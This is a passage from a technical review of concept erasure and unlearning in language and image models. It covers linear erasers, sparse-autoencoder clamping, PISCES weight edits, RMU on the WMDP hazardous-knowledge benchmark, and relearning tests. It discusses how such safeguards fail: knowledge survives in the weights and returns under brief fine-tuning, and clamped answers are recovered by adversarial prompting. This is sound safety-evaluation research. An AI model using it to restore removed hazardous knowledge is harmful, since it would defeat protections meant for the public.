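The overall means match, so a linear probe trained on all the texts gains nothing from this activation. But an auditor who looked only at chemistry texts could easily use it to recognise the hazardous ones. He and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays. After LEACE had removed information about the presence of a chest tube from a model's representations, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They also tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes and found that such leakage persisted in all four.

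An eraser at one layer doesn't stop later layers from computing the concept again. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations to the next layer, and fits a new eraser there. This avoids one weakness of Henry's multi-site ablations, which used directions from the intact model. In LLaMA-30B, a language model Meta released in 2023, scrubbing part of speech from every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.62. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.16, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Since part of speech matters in almost every sentence, *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts, and hazardous knowledge would be one.

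All these methods edit activations while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the edit. Lasting removal requires changing the weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), for example, tests a method that edits a model's token embeddings, the vectors from which the residual stream starts. A developer could build a linear projection into the weights that read from a layer, but the earlier weights that compute the concept would remain.

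### Erasing one concept and sparing others

If an eraser also removes related concepts, a fall in performance doesn't show which of them the model needed. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, measured how much concepts such as operands, carries and answer digits overlap in three language models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. Between 78% and 91% of concept pairs shared directions more than chance would predict.

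Kumar and colleagues then looked at the shapes, such as helices, that activations form as a concept's value changes. They removed a list of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for each shape grew stronger, which it did in only 19% of 1,330 cases. They attribute the other 81% to the related concepts, although some of this overlap is unavoidable, because the last digit of a product depends entirely on the last digits of the two factors. Interventions changed the models' outputs about equally often for shapes in the 19% and the 81%. A strong effect from removing a subspace is therefore poor evidence that the subspace belongs to the concept it is labeled with.

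Some linear erasers protect a chosen task. SPLINCE makes the class means equal while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task's labels. He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which equalises the means separately within each task group, such as patients with the same diagnosis. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had removed, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's level. With both methods, the user must specify in advance what to protect. No linear eraser can separate features that share one axis, like the opposed pair in the small autoencoder.

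*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) aims to remove nonlinear as well as linear traces of a concept while protecting other concepts, including those nobody has listed. The method trains a small neural network as a probe and computes how to change each activation vector so that the probe can detect less of the concept. It then takes a small step along only the part of that change that follows the directions in which nearby natural activations vary. After every eight steps it trains a new probe, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. Across 119 settings, including 13 language models, adding these steps to earlier erasers reduced how much of the concept new probes could detect, with little harm to other concepts.

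*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) measures the trade-off between removing a concept and preserving performance on the main task. It trains several erasers that weight independence from the concept differently, then tests how well new classifiers trained on the edited activations detect the concept and do the main task. Good scores here don't guarantee protection against every nonlinear probe, and *MUtE* (2026) still describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can achieve it without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because a network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form.

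### Checks for a subspace ablation

Removing a subspace from an unlearned model may change nothing, either because the model no longer uses the concept or because the ablation left the concept in place. Training a new probe on the ablated activations helps to distinguish these cases, and Jiang recommends this step before interpreting any ablation. The old probe's failure is not enough to show that the concept was removed. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a filter that shrinks selected directions without deleting them. New probes scored an average AUROC of 0.928 both with and without the filter, because a linear readout can compensate for any shrinkage short of zero. The auditor should test the new probe on texts not used to fit the eraser, and repeat the test within relevant subgroups, such as chemistry texts.

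The auditor also needs to remove random subspaces of the same size as a control. In Jiang's experiments, removing 256 random directions did almost no harm on one task and a great deal on another, so each task needs its own control. When an eraser removes most of a layer, as INLP did for grammatical dependencies in BERT, too little of the network may still work to support a conclusion, even with a matched control. In that case, it is better to remove a smaller subspace or use an eraser that changes the layer less, such as LEACE. Removing random directions doesn't show whether a related concept caused the effect, so the auditor should also remove subspaces for neighbouring concepts, such as ordinary toxicology in a test for nerve agents.

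Finally, the auditor should try nonlinear probes, such as small neural networks and kernel classifiers (which draw curved boundaries), and compare their scores with those on a model that was never taught the concept. Several kinds are worth using, because *LEACE* notes that erasers built against one kernel have not generalised well to others.

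## Attempts to remove concepts by switching off selected units

Some researchers try to remove a concept from a model by suppressing chosen units. Their experiments matter for an audit because the model definitely has the concept beforehand, so the results show how much a well-chosen ablation can do. Most of the experiments test only whether the concept still appears in the output.

### Setting biology latents to zero and below

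Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt to remove hazardous knowledge in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They used two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, and the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Gemma-2b-it answered 560 of these correctly, but some of its answers could have been lucky guesses. They therefore kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

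To choose latents, they measured how often each one was active on hazardous biology text and on Wikipedia text. They dropped any latent that was active too often on Wikipedia (for example, on more than 1% of tokens) and, from the rest, picked those most often active on the biology text.

Their main case study examines one latent in gemma-2b-it that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They picked a benchmark question that activated this latent and clamped the latent, meaning they fixed its activation at a chosen value.

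| Value of the latent | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Correct, with probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | Probability starts to move to one wrong option |
| −18 to −20 | That wrong option, with probability above 0.99 |

Setting the latent to zero, the ordinary form of ablation, had no effect. Clamping it to −20 is a different kind of intervention, which adds the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream with its sign reversed, at nearly twice the strength of the latent's highest natural activation on the benchmark (10.88). An intervention that large might change an answer even if the latent had never carried the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues checked this by clamping randomly chosen latents that were active on the same question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. The biology latent changed the answer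 with almost no damage elsewhere.

It's still unclear whether the clamp destroyed the model's knowledge or replaced it with something else, two possibilities that Farrell and colleagues distinguish. If the knowledge was destroyed, the model might guess and give different answers in different orders, but if it was replaced, the model should keep giving the same wrong answer. The clamped model was certain of a wrong answer, whereas one might expect a model that had lost the information to be unsure. It failed in 19 of the 24 orders, which is close to what guessing would give, but the number of failures alone doesn't show which happened, and it ranged from 2 to 24 for other latents and questions.

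They then clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents together in gemma-2-2b-it. This lowered the benchmark score about as much as RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes the weights. Clamping did more harm than RMU to the model's performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but less harm to its prediction of ordinary web text. Ten latents worked better than 20 or 50 on the web text, so using more latents mostly increased the damage.

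In one control, they kept the chosen latents as triggers, but whenever one became active they pushed along the direction of a random latent instead. This made unlearning much weaker in gemma-2-2b-it, which suggests that the biology directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well, so the chosen latents may have served only to detect biology, and the disruption itself may have caused the unlearning.

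*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result on the WMDP questions about computer security. Accuracy was 26.8% after suppressing the selected latents' directions and 30.2% after suppressing the same number of randomly drawn ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Choosing the latents carefully therefore lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points more than drawing them at random.

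### Clamping only when the input looks hazardous

Farrell and colleagues' clamp acts on any token that activates a chosen latent, including tokens in harmless text. Two methods from 2025 reduce the resulting damage by restricting when they intervene.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, chose latents by comparing hazardous biology text with harmless biology text rather than with Wikipedia. Their first method, Clamp Prime, works like the earlier clamp but ignores very weak activations. Their second, Refusal Clamp, changes a single other latent, automatically labeled as related to refusal, when a biology latent is active. The general-knowledge score in the table comes from four subjects of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test.

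| Gemma-2-2b | WMDP biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp brought the biology score closest to chance without changing the biology latents. It uses them only to detect when to intervene, so its success can't show that they held the knowledge. When Khoriaty and colleagues tried to force out one answer with an adversarial prompt, both the Refusal Clamp model and the RMU model produced gibberish. This too looks more like disrupted output than missing knowledge.

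Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, base the decision on the whole input. For an input x, their Dynamic SAE Guardrails compute

ρ(x) = tokens with at least one chosen latent active / all tokens

If 12 of a question's 20 tokens activate a chosen latent, ρ is 0.6. The method intervenes only when ρ exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of harmless texts would exceed it. It then clamps all the chosen latents to a large negative value at every token, whether or not they were active there.

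Muhamed and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it on 522 biology questions that it had answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. With the guardrails, accuracy on these questions fell to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' clamp. The model kept 99.3% of its accuracy on general questions. When they used the same latents without the threshold, strong clamping also removed the biology answers, but general accuracy fell. So the main gain came from better detection of hazardous questions, which let them use a clamp that would otherwise have reduced general accuracy too much.

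As with probes, a feature that detects biology text does not prove that the model contains knowledge of biology. *Suppression or Deletion* cites work in which sparse autoencoders extracted features even from models with random weights.

In image generators too, latents that detect a concept do not reliably control it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. Latents reliably located objects such as horses. Weak negative clamps left some of the horse in the picture, while strong ones produced activations unlike any the model normally has and caused obvious visual defects. Cassano and colleagues got cleaner results by using the latents only to find the patches containing the horse, then replacing the activations there with others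 from the same picture. On a benchmark of object removal, this raised the best score for autoencoder methods by 3.8 points to 95.3%. This also tests only whether the concept is absent from the output, since the method does not change the model's ability to draw horses.

### A filter and a change to the weights

All the language-model clamps described so far, except the audit's, are filters that run alongside the model. Like the linear erasers, they leave the weights unchanged, so they offer an open-weight model almost no protection. Farrell and colleagues say that the original knowledge is still in the weights.

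Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on the benchmark questions themselves. Its score soon rose and eventually passed that of the original model given the same fine-tuning. With the guardrails switched on at test time, the RMU model stayed at about 25% throughout. The fine-tuning had stored the answers in the weights, but the guardrails kept them out of the output. Muhamed and colleagues present this result as resistance to relearning. That is fair for an attacker who can only reach the model through the developer's servers, but the result isn't evidence that relearning the knowledge would be difficult for someone with the weights.

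Clamping may not suppress answers reliably. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that 90 of 91 WMDP biology answers suppressed by a clamp could still be recovered while the clamp was active.

### PISCES: editing latents in the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use latents to change the model permanently. Their method, PISCES, edits the columns of W_out, through which MLP neurons write to the residual stream. It has four steps:

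1. Work out which words each latent's decoder direction makes more or less likely. Keep the latents whose most affected words mainly concern the target concept, and check them by hand.
2. Run the autoencoder's encoder on every column of W_out, to measure how strongly each column contains each chosen latent. This is reasonable because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of these columns.
3. Select the columns in which a chosen latent comes close enough to its highest value in any column.
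4. In those columns, set the latent to a negative value, rebuild the column with the decoder, and write it back into the model.

The edit should remove only one component of a neuron's output, whereas ablating the neuron removes all of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edit only selected columns because rebuilding a column always introduces small errors, which add up across many columns.

The tests covered eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, with 50 open questions on each. The table gives average scores as percentages of the unedited model's score.

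| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the concept | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Questions about similar subjects | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Questions about the concept after further training | 51.5% | 65.4% |

The first row tests whether the model can still answer questions about the concept. PISCES did well, but on Llama RMU practically matched it, scoring 8.3% on the concept and 86.7% on similar subjects. On Gemma, the next best method at removing the concept scored 15% on it but kept only 53.9% of the accuracy on similar subjects. For Harry Potter, these subjects included *The Lord of the Rings*, so accuracy on them shows whether an edit also damages closely related knowledge.

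The last row concerns how easily a model relearns a removed concept, which few of the other experiments described here test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept, after removing the answers to the test questions from that text. Models edited with PISCES still recovered half to two-thirds of their original accuracy. Those edited with RMU did worse, recovering 79.4% on Gemma and 93.2% on Llama. On Gemma, an older fact-editing method, MEMIT, matched PISCES at 52.1%, but it had severely damaged the model's knowledge of similar subjects. Since the training text did not contain the answers, much of the knowledge had probably survived the edit. Some answers might also be deducible from the text, and finding out how many would require running the same test on a model that was never taught the concept.

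PISCES largely silences the concept with a lasting edit and makes relearning harder than the alternatives do, but the results in the fourth row do not support calling this erasure.

The method also depends on how well the dictionary's latents match the concept. It worked best on concepts with clear, specific latents, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, which had none. Across the eleven concepts, better-matched latents were associated with lower accuracy on the concept after removal (a correlation of −0.72). If hazardous concepts are more like uranium than golf, the method will work least well on the concepts developers most want to remove. It also doesn't change attention heads, which may store some knowledge too.

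### Masking latents fully or partly

PISCES and the clamps push latents below zero, which suggests that zeroing is too weak. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that zeroing can also be too crude. They worked with harmless concepts, such as parts of speech and news topics, in Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. Full masking zeroes every latent that is highly active for a concept. Partial suppression shrinks an activation according to how closely the latent, or that particular activation, is associated with the concept.

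Their own partial method, APP, estimates the probability p that an activation of that size came from the target concept, as opposed to the other concepts in the dataset. It then replaces the activation x with

x' = (1 − p) · x

If a latent has an activation of 4, and activations of that size come from sports news 75% of the time, removing sports leaves an activation of 1. The method ignores activations far outside the concept's usual range, where the estimate of that percentage would be unreliable.

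Fereidouni and colleagues scored each intervention as the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on the other concepts. They did the same with the model's confidence. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The table shows results for one dictionary of about 65,000 latents.

| Concepts | Method | Extra accuracy lost on target | Extra confidence lost on target | Rise in perplexity |
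|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Full masking | 0.602 | 0.006 | 4.76 |
| News topics | APP | 0.601 | 0.442 | 0.23 |
| Parts of speech | Full masking | 0 | 0.0003 | 1.71 |
| Parts of speech | APP | 0.302 | 0.270 | 0.34 |

On news topics, the two methods tied on accuracy, but full masking lowered the model's confidence almost equally on every topic and damaged its general predictions about 20 times as much as the other method did. On parts of speech, full masking wasn't selective at all. Across the four dictionaries tested on Gemma, it came last in 36 of 40 comparisons of accuracy and confidence.

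This is consistent with Farrell and colleagues' result, because they zeroed only one latent, which was too little to affect the answer, while Fereidouni and colleagues zeroed whole groups that included latents shared with other concepts. Using dictionary latents instead of the model's own activations helped partial suppression much more than full masking. APP did better on latents in 38 of 40 comparisons, but full masking did so in only 19.

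These experiments test whether the model stops expressing the concept on a labelling task. Partial suppression deliberately leaves some of the signal in place, and Fereidouni and colleagues did not train new probes to see whether the concept could still be detected.

Larger dictionaries, which split concepts more finely, sometimes make suppression more selective. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four models facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the 50 to 500 latents most specific to one author. They scaled the most specific of these latents down to about 2% of their activation and barely changed the least specific. The table shows the rise in prediction loss on the target author divided by the rise on the authors the models were meant to remember, averaged over layers.

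| Model | 4,000 latents | 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models most and the smallest not at all. Hatua and colleagues link this to less overlap between the latents active for the target and those active for the other authors. Reconstruction error could also explain it. The rest of the model ran on the autoencoder's reconstruction, so part of both rises may come from this error. A larger dictionary usually reduces the error, which could raise the ratio even if the latents were no more specific. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the model forgot, since a small loss on the target can still be several times a tiny loss elsewhere. Hatua and colleagues warn against presenting the method as certified deletion.

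### Van Gogh and dogs

Ablating a few units can remove one concept completely and leave another apparently unharmed. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) looked for "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. The name is misleading because each concept neuron is defined as a single weight in the cross-attention layers, where the text of the prompt influences the picture. They selected the weights with the largest effect on how well the picture matched the prompt.

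Mansi and colleagues switched off the 23 units they had found for "Van Gogh". This removed the painter's style but also spoiled unrelated pictures, such as a realistic portrait of a man, so these units apparently affect more than that style. When they switched off all 14 units for "dog", the model still drew dogs. They concluded that information about dogs is spread across the whole network and that the 14 units hold only part of it.

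Earlier work gives the Van Gogh result some support. *ConceptPrune* (2024) removed a different set of units from Stable Diffusion and also erased the style, while keeping the pictures realistic. Removing units chosen by the opposite criterion erased the object in the picture and kept the style.

It's less clear why styles should be easier to remove than dogs. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes objects as well-defined and local, and styles as complex concepts made up of colour, tone and brushwork, which would suggest the opposite. But that description is about how much of the picture a style covers, not how many units a network uses to produce it. The outcomes may also differ because of what counts as success, since a slightly damaged Van Gogh style may no longer look like Van Gogh, while a slightly damaged dog is still recognisable.

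The number of units selected also depends partly on the researchers' choice of threshold. Mansi and colleagues found 34 units with a loose threshold and 7 with a strict one. Switching off more units might have removed the dogs, but with more damage elsewhere.

The first result is also stronger evidence than the second. Dogs still appeared in the pictures, which proves that the ablation did not remove the concept. The absence of the style shows only that the ablation suppressed it on the prompts tried, and the evidence is a set of example pictures with no count of how often the style came back. For their own method, Mansi and colleagues fine-tune the selected weights instead of deactivating them, and they reselect the weights after every step because the set that matters keeps changing as the model adapts.

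### Four latents and insecure code

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, compared ablation while a model runs with ablation during training as ways to remove a tendency to write insecure code. Enkhbayar had fine-tuned small models on insecure code marked with warnings not to use it, but they still learned to produce it, in 76.7% of outputs compared with 16.7% before.

Enkhbayar then picked four latents that were more active when a model wrote insecure code. Clamping all four to zero while the model ran left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the latents clamped cut the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability.

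Enkhbayar's explanation is that the habit is distributed and redundant circuits compensate for the missing latents. That fits the evidence on self-repair, but the experiment didn't measure compensation. The four latents might have been the wrong ones, or the habit might have depended on the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. It is also unclear whether the clamp caused the success, because Enkhbayar doesn't report running the same fine-tuning without it.

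A rate of 0% again shows only that the measured output was absent, not that the concept was removed. Enkhbayar got the same 0% from an unmodified model by using a system prompt that warned it that its training might be compromised. The prompt changed none of the model's weights, so it removed nothing from the model.

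## Whether unlearned knowledge returns under further training

A relearning test goes further than the output tests used in most of the removal experiments above. The tester trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. If the model relearns much faster than one that never had the knowledge could learn it, it has probably kept some of that knowledge.

Further training can find knowledge that ablation misses, because the tester doesn't need to know which units hold it. Suppose 100 neurons each have an activation of 1 on questions about nerve agents, and each adds 0.015 to the score for the right answer, for a total of 1.5. An unlearning method lowers each neuron's weight by 0.02, so each now subtracts 0.005, the total falls to −0.5, and the model answers wrongly. Zeroing one neuron raises the score only to −0.495, and zeroing all 100 raises it only to 0.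 But if further training raises every weight by 0.001 per step, the score rises by 0.1 per step, becoming positive at the sixth step and returning to 1.5 after 20. A model that had never learned about nerve agents would have no neurons that respond to them like this, so training would first have to create those responses.

In the small autoencoder described earlier, restoring a single bias brought back much of the suppressed feature. An auditor can't count on finding the suppression in a single parameter in other networks.

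### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the standard test of hazardous knowledge and the unlearning method that later work most often attacks. The test, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the test asked about precursors, components and neighbouring topics instead. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the more sensitive ones.

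The method is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It fine-tunes the model on two losses:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary text

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

h_new(t) is the activation vector at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and h_old(t) is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction of length 1, c sets how far the first loss pushes the activations, and α sets the balance between the two losses. On hazardous text, the first loss pushes the layer's output towards the same long, meaningless vector, which later layers can't use. On ordinary text, the second loss keeps the output close to that of the frozen copy. Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

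| Model | Biology before | Biology after | General knowledge before | General knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

Guessing scores 25% on both tests. Linear probes for the right answer did only slightly better than chance, so RMU came close to both stopping the model from giving the right answers and preventing probes from recovering them. However, it also greatly reduced the model's performance on introductory virology and computer security.

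RMU's loss doesn't refer to any particular fact, and every layer outside the three it updates keeps its original weights, including any that store facts about pathogens. Li, Pan and colleagues, who designed RMU for companies that run their own models, wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" and left relearning in open-weight models to future work. An auditor ablating single units would probably find nothing, because RMU displaces activations along a random direction that involves nearly every dimension of the residual stream, and switching off one neuron is unlikely to undo that.

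### Experiments from 2024

In the earliest of these relearning studies, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned neurons from small models that they had trained to label names in text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the F1 score for labelling names of all kinds fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915.

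Retraining also changed which layer held the most neurons for the concept. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer contained 22% of the neurons most associated with place names, more than any other layer. After retraining, it contained 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. Neurons that took over the concept tended to have responded to something similar before. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred" also came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Fine-tuning a model can therefore make a list of the units that carry a concept out of date.

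The speed of the recovery is harder to interpret because the retraining data contained place names, so the models may have learned the concept afresh. The study didn't compare them with a model that had never learned place names. It's also unclear whether the pruned neurons were especially important for the concept. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, pruning the place-name neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

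*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu et al., 2024) found that training on loosely related, harmless text can bring back unlearned material, an effect known as benign relearning. For example, after training on general articles about the Harry Potter books, an unlearned model recited passages from the novels.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned facts into two groups, where facts in one group could not be inferred from facts in the other. They then trained the models on one group and tested them on the other, so any improvement had to come from knowledge the models already had. For facts learned during the original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

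Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with the same kind of split in *Not All Change Is Damage*. They used RMU to remove facts about fictional authors from Qwen3-4B, and its score for how closely its answers matched the correct ones fell from 92.2 to 14.6. Retraining on a tenth of the available forgotten facts raised the score on the others to 89.1. Practice with the question format can't explain this, because a model unlearned with a different method, NPO, stayed at 18.8 after the same retraining.

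NPO doesn't always resist retraining, however. In the TRIAGE experiments described below, a Llama model unlearned with NPO went from 52.9% back up to 69.4% on WMDP biology questions after brief retraining. A method may resist retraining on one body of facts but not on another.

### Networks whose weights can be read

In a language model, researchers have to infer from behaviour what the weights still hold. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using networks small enough to read. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula such as

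(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈) or …

The formula is true when all the variables in at least one clause (bracket) are true. Each clause stands for a concept. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer's weights. A neuron that detects the first clause has clearly positive weights on x₁ to x₄. Other neurons cancel the false positives that occur when variables from several incomplete clauses are true together.

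Kodama and colleagues used three methods to remove one or two clauses from each network. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the target clause wrong. The task-vector method trains a copy to recognise the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data that leave out the target clause. They chose the settings on a reference formula so that the network never recognised the target clause but still recognised the others.

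They then compared the weights before and after by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Finally, they trained each network again for up to 60 rounds and counted the clause as recovered once the network recognised it in 80% of test cases. For formulas whose clauses share no variables, the table gives the distance for the clause-detecting neurons, then the share of networks that recovered the clause, with the median number of rounds in brackets.

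| Method | Distance from original | Trained on target clause | Trained on other clauses only | Trained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 100% (7) | 46% (37) | 100% (9) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 100% (10) | 83% (14) | 100% (10) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 100% (17) | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent had left the clause's encoding almost unchanged, and nearly half of the networks recovered the clause without training on any examples of it. Recovery was more common when clauses shared variables. In that case, training on other clauses restored the target in 83% of the gradient-ascent networks, all of the task-vector networks, and 6% of the distilled networks, where it happened near the end of the 60 rounds. Recovery from other clauses alone is therefore rare after distillation, but can happen when the concepts overlap.

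The distilled networks are also close to a control that was never taught the target clause, because they started from random weights and saw no examples of it. They needed 17 rounds to learn the clause, compared with 7 for the gradient-ascent networks. Seventeen is therefore a fair estimate of how many rounds it takes to teach the clause for the first time to a network that already knows the others.

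The distilled networks never recovered the clause within 60 rounds when trained on all the clauses together. Kodama and colleagues suggest that it is hard to add another clause to the new encoding of the others. A tester who trained the networks only on this mixture would have concluded that they couldn't relearn the clause.

The distance of about 1 for distillation is weak evidence that the clause is gone. Two networks that start from different random weights need not encode a clause in the same neurons, so they would probably be about that far apart even if both had learned it. A distance near 0 does show that the old encoding survived. The better evidence for removal is that training on the other clauses almost never brought the clause back.

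### Evidence that recovery reverses the erasure

A clause could come back for two reasons. The erasure may be so slight that almost any disturbance of the weights undoes it, or training on other clauses may pull the weights back towards their old values. To find out which, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes for each neuron and clause. One, d₀, leads from the erased weights back to the original ones. The other, d_f, leads from the erased weights to the retrained ones. They split d_f into a part parallel to d₀ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

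parallel fraction = length of the parallel part / length of d_f

Suppose returning to the original weights would take a change of (0.3, 0.4), and retraining changes the weights by (0.2, 0.2). The part of the retraining change that is parallel to the return direction has length 0.28, and the whole retraining change has length 0.283, so the parallel fraction is 0.99. If retraining moved the weights in a random direction, this fraction would average about 0.42 for a clause of four variables and 0.29 for one of eight.

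Across 13 combinations of clause size, clause number and number of targets, the average fractions after task-vector erasure ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. After gradient ascent, they ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 for the erased clauses and were as low as 0.71 for the other clauses. Random drift can't explain these figures, so Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding.

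Reversal is the most natural reading, but two features of the measure weaken the case for it. The fraction ignores sign, so a change that moved the weights further from their original values along the same line would also score 1. The variables in a clause also have interchangeable roles, so any training may tend to raise or lower their weights together. Both changes would then lie close to the same line even if retraining had no particular tendency to restore the old encoding. Reversal is still the better explanation because the clause returned.

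### When little knowledge comes back

A slow or small recovery looks like good news, but it has several possible causes. *TRIAGE*, a framework from September 2026, helps to separate them. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied it to 12 unlearning methods and four language models. For each weight θ_i, they measure how sensitive the model's loss is to that weight on a given set of texts:

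F_i = average over the texts of (∂loss / ∂θ_i)²

They then calculate how far unlearning has shifted the whole list of sensitivities, as a percentage of its original size, for the hazardous text, for harmless text from the same field, and for unrelated text from Wikipedia. They assign the class from the first row of the table that matches the pattern of the three shifts.

| Class | Pattern |
|---|---|
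| No-op | All three shifts are below 1.5% |
| Globally destructive | The shift on unrelated text is above 1% and at least 75% as large as the larger of the other two |
| Partially localised | The shift is larger on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field |
| Collateral dominant | The shift is at least as large on the harmless text from the same field |

The classes describe where a model changed, but they don't show whether it lost any knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore also gave most of the unlearned models the same small amount of further training on text from the forget set. On Zephyr-7B, this restored almost all the accuracy lost on the WMDP biology and security questions after unlearning with RMU or RSV, two methods that shift activations. The original model averaged 54.6% on the two sets of questions. With the extra training, the RMU model's average rose from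 26.5% to 54.2%, and the RSV model's rose from 26.6% to 53.4%.

The experiment had no control model that had never been taught the knowledge, so some answers could have come from the training text. But the text was a small sample and the test has more than 3,000 questions, so the text is unlikely to have taught the model nearly everything it had lost.

The size of the recovery in Llama-3.1-8B should be compared with the model's scores before unlearning, which were 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on general knowledge.

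| Method | Class | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | No-op | 70.5% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| RMU | Partially localised | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Neither RSV nor gradient ascent shows any recovery. RSV removed nothing from this model, so there was no lost knowledge to recover. Gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that it could answer hardly any questions on any subject, and a little training on biology text didn't repair it. Someone who saw only the recovery figures would rank these two methods as the most successful and RMU as a failure.

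A clean removal would leave accuracy on hazardous questions near chance, keep general knowledge intact and allow little recovery under further training. None of the 44 models that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained met all three criteria. Severe damage to a model's general abilities does not guarantee that its hazardous knowledge is gone, either. Gradient ascent reduced Zephyr-7B's general-knowledge score to 26.3%, but its accuracy on the hazardous questions still rose by 0.1652 after further training.

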